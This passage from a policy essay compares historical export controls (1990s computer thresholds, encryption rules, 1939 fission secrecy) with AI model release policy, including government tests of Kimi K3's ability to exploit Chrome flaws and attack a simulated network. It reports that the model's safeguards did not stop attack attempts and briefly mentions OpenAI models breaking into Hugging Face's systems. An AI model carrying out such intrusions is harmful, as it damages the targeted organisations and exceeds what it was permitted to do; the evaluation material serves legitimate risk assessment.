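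In some fields, open models hardly trailed closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological know-how and troubleshooting, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Answering such questions is easier than making a weapon, so the result doesn't place any model on NTIA's grid. It shows, however, that the runway between closed and open models can be close to zero for an ability that worries officials.

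### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI then tested it and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test is UK AISI's 32-step network.

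| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network completed, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The figure of zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

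Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. As in the earlier tests on this network, the sample was small, at ten attempts, and nobody was actively defending the network. The gap on code execution is far too large to be chance, although it comes from a single piece of software.

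The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers ordinarily get those models with the safeguards on. An attacker might find Kimi K3 without effective safeguards more useful than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

### What the gap means for a control on closed models

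A control on a closed American model can withhold only capabilities that the best open model lacks. In July 2026, a licence requirement for a closed model no better than GLM-5.2 would have done almost nothing to hinder a hostile service, which could have downloaded an equivalent model. Foreign availability was a much weaker objection to controlling the leading closed models, which could exploit about half the test flaws to take full control of a machine. Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them. A hostile service that got past the leading models' safeguards, or stole their weights, would therefore have gained a capability it could not download.

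But that advantage would not last. In the invented example, a perfect control on the better model saves $100 million a year. If an open model with the same abilities appears after six months, the control saves only $50 million in total. Officials could keep a lead of some months by controlling each new closed model in turn, but American developers would lose foreign customers the whole time.

The lag between closed and open models also limits how long a government can study a danger before it spreads. NTIA took nine months to deliver the advice that Biden asked for, and BIS took 18 months to replace the AI diffusion rule after it stopped enforcing it. UK AISI measured a lag of only four to seven months, so a government that starts writing a rule after a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after an open model has it. With that lag, an open model would match the April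 2026 version of Mythos between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against this kind of projection, because Mythos was an unusually large jump and open developers may take longer to repeat it.

### What waiting bought and cost

American developers kept publishing weights, and researchers and companies kept using them, without a licensing system that might have targeted the wrong models. Open models also proved useful for defence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to help fend off the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller countries as a hedge against another order like the one in June.

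But Chinese models now provide much of this benefit. According to the National Law Review, they account for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. A US restriction in 2024 would not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing their models, so the decision to wait is at most partly responsible for these benefits and for any harm that Kimi K3 does.

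The decision mattered most for the models that the United States could still control. In 2024, according to NTIA, many American open models were better than most closed models built elsewhere, and foreign developers were already borrowing the design of Meta's Llama 2. Restricting the next American releases might have slowed those developers, though nobody knows by how much, and Llama 2 was already out. By July 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and a US licensing rule could do little about them. By waiting, the United States lost much of its influence over open models, though it had never been able to restrict them everywhere.

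The record of misuse doesn't settle whether that was a bad trade. NTIA observed that state-linked hackers had used ChatGPT even though open models were available, and GTG-1002 later chose a closed model too. This could mean that serious attackers prefer closed models, in which case publishing weights does less harm than critics fear. But misuse of closed models may also just be easier to detect, since OpenAI and Anthropic can detect misuse on their own computers, while a developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. The government was waiting for evidence of harm from open models, where misuse is hardest to observe.

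Tests before publication avoid that problem, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. If the assessment had shown that the model could take over machines as reliably as the American models, defenders would have had four days' warning. Only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have withheld the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published them.

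## Computer export thresholds in the 1990s

Before BIS set a compute threshold for AI models, it used a similar one for computers. In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export "high-performance computers", which it defined mainly by a single measure of how fast their hardware could calculate in principle, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

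The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports of the fastest computers. In 1991, they set the definition of a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). Many foreign buyers of computers above that level had to accept conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine. The Commerce Department raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994, although the Clinton administration had hoped for 2,000. By 1998, a personal computer with an Intel Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS (General Accounting Office, *Export Controls*, 1998), more than twice the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

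In January 1996, the administration replaced the single figure with different thresholds for four groups of countries.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Brazil, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
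| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Almost always, and officials would normally refuse |

For tier 3, the rule combined a list-based control with an end-use control. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer of a 5,000-MTOPS machine was civilian.

### The test in *Building on the Basics*

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned Goodman and colleagues to help them choose the new thresholds. The study starts from three premises, all of which have to be true for a control to make sense:

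1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and weaker machines can't solve them or can solve them only badly.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these or similar problems.
3. The machines have features that make it possible to control them effectively.

There is no reason for the control if either of the first two is false, and it won't work if the third is false, however dangerous the machines are.

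The third premise gives a lower bound for the threshold. Goodman and colleagues looked for the most powerful machine that governments and manufacturers could no longer keep track of at a tolerable cost. They considered a machine's size, price and age, the number sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily its owner could upgrade it. One Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could start with a small version below the threshold and add processor boards later without telling anyone. Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

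The first premise gives an upper bound on the threshold, which is the computing power needed by the least demanding military applications that uncontrollable machines still cannot run. A higher threshold would allow the export of computers that can run those applications. In weather forecasting, for example, a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast with a resolution of 120 kilometres. Military planners wanted a resolution of 45 kilometres for tasks such as planning air operations and landings, which required more than 10,000 MTOPS. American military forecasters used Cray computers rated at 10,625 MTOPS and considered them barely adequate.

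For weather forecasting alone, the threshold in mid-1995 could reasonably have been set between about 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. A threshold of 3,000 would have covered machines that a determined buyer could get anyway, and one of 12,000 would have left uncontrolled the computers that the forecasts needed. Other applications, such as processing some radar images, clustered at about 7,000, so Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to set the threshold higher. They also expected that within a few years the lower bound would pass the 10,000 MTOPS needed for forecasting, after which forecasting would no longer justify a control.

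An application can need far less computing power than its users have. Lockheed's engineers designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe of 189 MTOPS, but senior staff estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Goodman and colleagues therefore asked people for the least powerful computer that would do the job. They admit that the answers were rather subjective, and they had only about three months for the study. Even so, asking for the minimum was better than assuming that an adversary would need computers as powerful as those American engineers used.

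The test is weakest on the second premise. All these figures came from American programmes, so they show what American forecasters needed, but not whether China had the weather data, software or forces to benefit from a similar forecast. *Building on the Basics* includes a general table of what several countries could do with fast computers, but leaves the question mainly to policymakers and intelligence agencies.

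### What GAO examined

Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to review the 1996 decision after American companies had exported computers to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

GAO examined the study, some classified briefing material and the government's deliberations, and interviewed officials, manufacturers and scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It made two main criticisms. First, Goodman and colleagues had not supported their claim that machines below certain levels were uncontrollable. For example, they had not calculated the cost of tracking the machines, and their estimate of how many units became hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand.

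Second, nobody had properly assessed what countries of concern would do with the computers. The departments had wanted the study to cover this, but its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. A former Defense Department official said that his department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials had instead sorted countries into tiers by six criteria, including evidence of weapons programmes, relations with the United States and the quality of their export controls. An exporter could learn from the tiers which countries to worry about, but not whether a 6,000-MTOPS computer would help any of them build a better weapon.

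Some of that information already existed. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had studied how countries of concern could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department had not obtained their work before the decision. The Energy Department completed a formal study in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds changed. According to GAO, the study concluded that:

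- China's nuclear programme could gain the most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests and simulation had to replace them.
- India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had collected data from their own nuclear tests in May 1998.
- Russia would gain less, since it already had a great deal of test experience.
- A country building its first simple weapons could manage with personal computers.

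This is much closer to a threat model than anything officials used in 1995. It names countries, describes how the computers would help them and identifies what else each country would need. It also shows that a single threshold was a poor measure of danger, because the same computer became more useful to India after India tested a weapon.

### The government's answer

The Commerce Department replied that the old controls were "a relic of the Cold War". It said it had based the decision on rapid technical change, the wide availability of the machines, the difficulty of controlling them and the limited number of military applications that needed them. It argued that computing power was secondary in many of those applications, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's military industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce supplied nothing beyond the 1995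 study. In its list of critical military technologies, the Defense Department described high-performance computing as important for modern warfare and weapons of mass destruction.

The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks in 1995 and that the study was only one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources officials named and found no analysis of how particular countries would use the machines. The National Security Council refused to show GAO the data and analyses from the interagency discussions, which might have included a relevant assessment. But Defense provided no document showing how it had considered the risks, and its former official's account suggests that no such assessment existed, at least in his department.

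GAO and Commerce also meant different things by availability. GAO asked whether China or India could buy comparable machines from other countries. It found few foreign competitors, and the main ones were in countries with similar export controls. Commerce was more worried that American machines would reach these buyers through resellers and second-hand sales. Both could be right, because American machines could be resold even if few foreign companies made comparable ones. But neither had good figures on such resales. GAO also asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines, and the agencies had none.

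If true, the controllability argument would have answered much of GAO's complaint about threats, because a threat assessment can't make a machine controllable. Most of the range that the Energy Department linked to India and Pakistan was below the lowest level that Goodman and colleagues thought could be controlled. The missing assessment mattered more for machines between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The administration freed these for civilian buyers in tier 3, although the study estimated that the government could still control them for another year or so.

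The administration did not follow the study consistently either. It kept a 2,000-MTOPS threshold for military buyers in tier 3, although the study had concluded that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the threshold. A low threshold for known weapons laboratories may have been sensible, since it gave prosecutors a rule to enforce, but nobody seems to have written that reasoning down.

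### Who has to prove what

GAO demanded specific evidence from a government that wanted to lift a restriction, whereas people usually demand it from a government that wants to impose one, as James Lewis did over Anthropic's models. Congress also required the executive branch to justify higher computer thresholds in a report identifying militarily significant uses of computers at the new levels and assessing their impact on national security. The administration sent a report in July 1999, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that it did not fully meet the requirements.

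The same gap in knowledge can therefore count against either side, depending on who has to supply the evidence. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain country could use a 6,000-MTOPS computer for weapons work. The control has not been justified by the test in *Building on the Basics*, because the second premise is unproven, but lifting it has not been justified either by the standard that GAO and Congress applied.

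A rule that always favoured the existing control would have kept the threshold at 195 MTOPS until somebody had studied every country of concern, and by then it would have covered home computers. But officials could have dropped controls without finding out what they prevented if the rule had always favoured lifting them.

Goodman and colleagues suggest, as a partial answer, that those who most want looser controls could reasonably bear some of the burden and cost of showing that a military application no longer needs a controlled machine. Computer companies could supply much of that evidence, because they know what their products can do and how many they have sold, but they could not find out what a Chinese weapons laboratory was planning. The government should gather that evidence whether it wants to tighten or loosen the rule, and in 1995 it could have started by asking its own nuclear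 laboratories.

### Whether the thresholds worked

The looser rules sharply reduced the number of licences. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 77 such computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences, according to GAO. Nearly three quarters of the computers exported in this period went to tier 1 countries, so most of the commercial benefit came from sales that did not raise security concerns.

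Congress then tightened the procedure for tier 3. From February 1998, exporters had to tell Commerce about every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials had ten days to object. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that most of 938 proposed sales to apparently civilian buyers went ahead without a licence. Commerce also had to check the machines after delivery. It completed 104 of the 390 checks required for exports in fiscal year 1998, all with favourable results. These results are limited evidence of peaceful use, because an inspector can confirm where a computer is much more easily than what it has been used to calculate.

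By December 2000, GAO had concluded that the whole system was ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the thresholds applied to individual machines, but a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed a controlled one. GAO also called MTOPS "outdated and invalid" as a measure of computer performance.

This is in tension with GAO's objections to raising the thresholds. If China could get the same power by linking cheaper machines, selling it a faster one would do little extra harm. But clusters were better at some tasks than others. In one test described by Goodman and colleagues, up to 16 linked workstations ran a weather model four times slower than a single-processor Cray, and adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. A threshold might therefore still have delayed some military work in 2000, though the length of the delay depended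 on how much networking had improved since that test. GAO wanted the government to assess possible fixes, including their cost and technical feasibility, before abandoning the controls.

The administration's forecasts of availability were also sometimes wrong. Officials justified a later threshold increase partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. IT World Canada reports that GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a machine. GAO called the decision "analytically weak", partly because officials had again failed to address how other countries might use the computers for military purposes.

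## Encryption controls and the argument from secret evidence

The National Security Council never showed GAO its papers on computer exports, so GAO could not tell whether they contained a proper threat assessment. Secrecy caused a larger dispute over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, American intelligence officials argued that selling strong encryption abroad would damage national security, and so would publishing their evidence. Congress asked for an independent study, and most members of the committee that wrote it received security clearances.

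### Why encryption counted as a munition

For most of history, secret codes belonged to governments. The State Department therefore kept encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons. An item went on the list if officials considered it "inherently military in character", regardless of how the buyer planned to use it. But by the 1990s, banks relied on encryption to transfer money, and software companies wanted to build it into ordinary office programs.

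The choice of list also determined how much evidence officials needed, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains. The State Department could refuse a licence for a munition on general grounds of national interest, take as long as it liked and ignore similar foreign products. No court could review its decision. For items on the Commerce Department's list, officials had 120 days to decide and needed a specific reason to refuse a licence, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a banned country. They also had to consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent.

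The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The committee found no specific analytical basis for that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years, although a government could afford thousands of such machines.

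### What officials feared

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications, work known as signals intelligence. The National Research Council's committee described two ways in which encryption makes this harder. Strong encryption can make a message unreadable, and even weak encryption makes the important messages hard to find if everybody uses it.

Suppose intercepting a message costs $1, decoding one costs $100, and one message in 1,000 matters. Finding and reading that message costs $1,100 if it is the only one encrypted, but $101,000 if all 1,000 are, because analysts must then decode every message to find it. The prices are invented, but the calculation follows the committee's formula.

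Officials wanted to control ordinary software, not just sales to known enemies, because much of the harm would come from millions of harmless users. Their argument therefore did not depend on a named adversary. They also told the committee that encryption could help foreign governments and companies hide work on missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and help hostile forces keep military operations secret.

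They could point to a long record of success in signals intelligence. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, decoded Japanese messages allowed the US Navy to concentrate its limited forces in the right place. The NSA told the committee that signals intelligence had been worth tens of billions of dollars to American industry over several years. William P. Crowell, the agency's deputy director, told a House committee that analysing foreign communications had helped shorten global wars and avert regional ones (Crowell, 1997).

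These are good reasons to value signals intelligence, but they don't show how much of it the export controls preserved. Major powers already used codes they had developed themselves, and the United States intercepted some traffic that no known method could decode. The controls mainly helped against smaller governments, companies and groups that would have used American products if they could get them. Nobody published an estimate of how much intelligence came from those targets.

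The police had a different worry. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, warned that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would soon talk freely by telephone because his agents could no longer understand their encrypted calls. He cited two cases in which encrypted files had already caused problems, one involving a plot in the Philippines to blow up an American airliner and assassinate the Pope, and the other involving child pornography. The committee found that criminals' use of encrypted voice calls had not yet been a significant problem, but it expected encrypted files to become one. Freeh's forecast may therefore have been reasonable even though he had few cases to support it.

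Export controls affected American criminals only indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay to make separate domestic and export versions of a product. The controls therefore also influenced what Americans could buy, and law-abiding users got weaker protection as a result. The committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's customer support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site.

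### The case for keeping the evidence secret

Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, defended secrecy in a 1982 article quoted by the National Research Council, arguing that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. For example, if the NSA said whose messages it expected to lose access to, it would also reveal whose messages it could read.

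Something similar had happened with Libya in 1986, when press reports revealed that the United States had decoded Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque that killed an American soldier. Libya changed its codes and bought advanced encryption equipment from a Swiss company. A senior American official described the purchase as one of the downsides of having used the messages to win public and allied support.

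The committee accepted that some secrets were legitimate, but it pointed out that governments had also used secrecy to hide badly conceived policies. Defenders of a secret policy often say, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". This may be true, but the people who would have to take it on trust are the least likely to do so.

### What the cleared committee concluded

The National Research Council advises the US government on behalf of the national academies of science, engineering and medicine. Its committee had 16 members, including a retired NSA official, a former attorney general, computer executives and the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman. The committee's chair, the law professor Kenneth Dam, wrote that some members were deeply suspicious of government. Congress had told the Defense Department to make the NSA cooperate fully.

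Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had full clearance and received classified briefings. According to the committee's report, they found that people could debate encryption policy "in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". The committee published no classified annex and held back no findings or recommendations because of secrecy.

The cleared members said the secret details mattered to officials deciding what to do in a specific case, but were not central to the arguments about general policy. For example, the briefings covered the intelligence activities of particular countries. An official dealing with one of those countries needs to know that it is one of them, but for a debate about general policy it is enough to know that some countries will always be unfriendly.

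Applied to AI, the finding supports open debate about a general rule, such as a compute threshold for model weights. It offers much less support for demanding every fact behind an urgent order to one company, because the committee thought secret details mattered in specific cases like that.

The committee also agreed with the intelligence agencies that wider use of encryption would reduce what they could learn, and it accepted that the controls had slowed encryption's spread. But it expected much of the loss of intelligence to happen eventually anyway, and it thought better protection for American companies and a stronger software industry were worth the short-term risk. It therefore recommended relaxing the export controls progressively but not eliminating them.

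The committee recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export if manufacturers gave the government their technical specifications in confidence. Officials would raise the limit as technology improved. According to the National Research Council's press release, companies should also be able to export products with longer keys if users agreed to give the US government access to the decoded information. The committee also wanted faster licensing and a continued embargo on "rogue" countries. Keeping some controls would give the agencies time to adjust and let officials see the effects of each relaxation before relaxing the controls further. Dam (1997) later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the conclusions and recommendations were unanimous.

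### How the controls loosened

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* shows that within four years the government had gone further than the committee recommended. At first the government tied exports to "key recovery", a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can use.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Nearly all non-military encryption moves to the Commerce Department's list. Companies may export 56-bit products if they agree to develop key recovery within two years. |
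| 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products to most countries after one review, without that promise. Insurers, health organisations and foreign subsidiaries of American companies may get stronger products. |
| January 2000 | After a technical review, companies may export keys of any length to non-government users outside seven countries that the United States considers supporters of terrorism. |
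| October 2000 | The rules largely stop distinguishing between government and other users in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. |

The move to Commerce's list would otherwise have required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether foreign companies sold similar products. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, exempted encryption from that requirement. He declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that disclosing the facts about those products to the public or the courts could reveal classified information.

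There was a plausible reason for this. Whether a foreign product is comparable depends partly on whether the NSA can break it, and an official answer would tell hostile governments which product to buy. But the order removed the test that critics were best placed to apply. Trusted Information Systems, an American company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, though it had obtained only a small share of the products whose brochures it held. The committee looked at some of the foreign brochures and found serious weaknesses, such as very short keys, but had no reason to think similar American products were better. A study by Commerce and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. The public evidence therefore showed many specialised foreign products but few convenient ones, and the companies' stronger argument was about competitors who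 might appear later.

The best documented reason for the changes is commercial. In a November 1996 memorandum, Clinton cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. Complaints from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates later led officials to broaden the January 2000 rules before issuing them.

The courts also put pressure on the administration, though it is hard to say how much. Daniel Bernstein had challenged the State Department's rules as unconstitutional, and Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department just before Judge Patel ruled on the case in December 1996. In May 1999, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Commerce's rules unlawfully restrained speech, and the administration announced its largest relaxation of the controls that September. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, and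 other courts had sided with the government. The rulings generally depended on whether judges saw code as expression or as a working tool, so they did not settle whether exports harmed intelligence gathering.

New evidence about harm seems to have mattered least. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the relaxations does not mention any finding that intelligence losses would be smaller than officials had feared. On the contrary, the NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, told a House subcommittee in March 1999 that a bill to end most of the controls would prevent timely gathering of intelligence, according to USIS Washington File's *Excerpt* (1999). She and the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, argued against the bill in July, according to Nextgov's *DOD* (1999). Attorney General Janet Reno spoke of "clear risks" to public safety in *Testimony of Janet Reno* (1999).

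Two months later, their own administration gave up much of what they had defended. The secret evidence may have been weaker than they had implied, or the White House may have believed them but decided that the commercial benefits outweighed the loss. Another possible explanation is that the remaining controls preserved enough of the value. Companies still had to submit products for technical review, which let the government learn how American encryption worked, one of the controls' original purposes.

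The agencies' public claims about what relaxing the controls would do were mostly forecasts, and the agencies do not appear to have published a tally of what they lost after 2000. Such a tally would be difficult to make because analysts cannot know what was in the messages they failed to read. The lack of one is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

### Checking a claim that rests on secret evidence

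A government may have a specific threat model and not publish it. When members of the House asked for the factual basis of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the lack of a public answer did not show that officials had no evidence. But officials without evidence would have the same reason to keep quiet, so the silence does not support the order either. Someone has to check the government's claim without exposing its sources.

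Cleared outside reviewers can judge whether the secret evidence supports the policy, and including sceptics in the group can show whether they find it convincing. Reviewers can also compare the official account with what other people know. For instance, national security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications to export encryption. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had told them informally to expect a refusal. A reviewer who heard only from the agencies might have accepted an approval rate that was accurate but misleading.

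However, reviewers cannot be sure that they have seen everything. The committee admitted that it could not tell evidence an agency had withheld from evidence that did not exist. It trusted the briefings partly because the agencies had every reason to make their best case. That is a good reason to think they did not hide evidence in favour of the controls, but they could still have hidden evidence against them. The committee's other reason was that several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters and heard nothing that conflicted with their experience, which is more reassuring on this point.

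Outside review is also slow. The committee took 18 months from its first meeting, while the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A standing panel whose members already had clearances could work faster, but they might become too close to the agencies they reviewed.

Closed briefings can reach legislators more quickly, and legislators can change the law if the evidence does not convince them. The public learns much less from them. According to LEXIS-NEXIS's abstract, the published record of the House Armed Services Committee's July 1999 hearing omits classified material. That committee and the House Intelligence Committee both approved much more restrictive versions of the encryption bill than the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees did. Secret evidence may have persuaded them, or they may already have been more sympathetic to the military and intelligence agencies,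 with which they worked closely. An outsider cannot tell which from the votes. A closed briefing shows that elected officials had a chance to ask questions, but not that the answers were good or that anyone in the room had the technical knowledge to challenge them.

An unclassified summary lets everyone test the reasoning. The committee's report explained how encryption raises the cost of intelligence without revealing which countries' messages the NSA could read. Readers could follow the arithmetic and ask how the controls would affect countries that made their own codes, but they could not check whether the classified facts were true or whether officials had left out facts that weakened their case.

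A summary about an AI model could state whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to gain access to it, how, and how confident the agencies were, without naming the service or the source. It could usually include more about marginal risk than officials could publish about encryption. Revealing which foreign encryption the NSA could not break would have helped its targets, but testers can show that a rival model finds the same software flaws without exposing an intelligence source, and they can withhold the details of unrepaired flaws. Cleared reviewers could then confirm that the rest of the summary fairly reflects the secret evidence.

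## Secrecy in fission research before the atomic bomb

Early in 1939, Leo Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing research that might lead to an atomic bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, feared what German scientists might do with the results. He had no secret evidence of the kind that officials claimed to have when they defended encryption controls, and no country had a bomb programme at the time.

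Szilard had been thinking about the problem since 1933. Neutrons are uncharged particles found in the nuclei of atoms. He realised that if one neutron could split an atom and release two more, those two could split other atoms in a growing chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of any element in which the reaction would work. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that physicists had no good reason in 1934 to think the idea workable, and that they saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as "kind of a crank".

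In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Germany that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard and every other nuclear physicist who read the news now had a candidate for his reaction.

### The appeal to Paris

A chain reaction was possible only if fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the Germans from learning whether it did, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), Fermi puts the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi answers that 10% is not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's figure was a guess about the physics, and the chance of a German bomb was presumably lower, because a bomb required many further steps.

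On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also investigating whether fission released neutrons. He suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing if it did, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, explains that the French therefore had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first. When no cable came for weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

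Szilard and Walter Zinn had found the same thing on 3 March, in an experiment that took one afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed it by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay publication. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, so that journals could record who made each discovery first, but that the journals not print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Under the plan, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

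The plan nearly worked. Two leading British physicists supported it. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with it although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

The French refused. They disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. They also thought that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. A news report had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published the same discovery. On 7 April, Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish, and his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of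 about 2.5.

George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided to release the American papers too, partly because he mistakenly believed the results had leaked. Rabi had concluded this after finding that a physicist in Illinois knew them, but the physicist had learned them from Szilard after promising to keep them secret.

At this stage Szilard knew that Germans had discovered fission and that Germany had excellent physicists. He knew of no German programme because none existed yet. That changed after the French estimate appeared on 22 April. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about uranium, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results triggered official research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

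This is good evidence that publication affected when the German programme began, but weaker evidence that silence would have prevented it, because German physicists already knew about fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves. However, few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to do so, and with war approaching, even a delay of several months might have mattered.

### Voluntary review in the United States

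After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists continued, although a little more evidence of German work had emerged. In an August 1939 letter drafted by Szilard, Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He wrote again in March 1940 to say that secret uranium research had spread to a second institute in Berlin. Einstein was right about the research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, later wrote that officials had assigned nuclear physicists to the problem as early as September 1939. But neither of Einstein's letters showed that Germany was building a bomb.

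The US government had set up a committee on uranium but would not impose secrecy. Szilard asked it to act and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. In April 1940, an admiral at one of the committee's meetings told the scientists that they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

Szilard had already withheld his own February 1940 paper, which concluded that a reactor using uranium and graphite would probably work. He also used the paper to pressure officials, proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on the research. Fermi then measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after Pegram asked him to.

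In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

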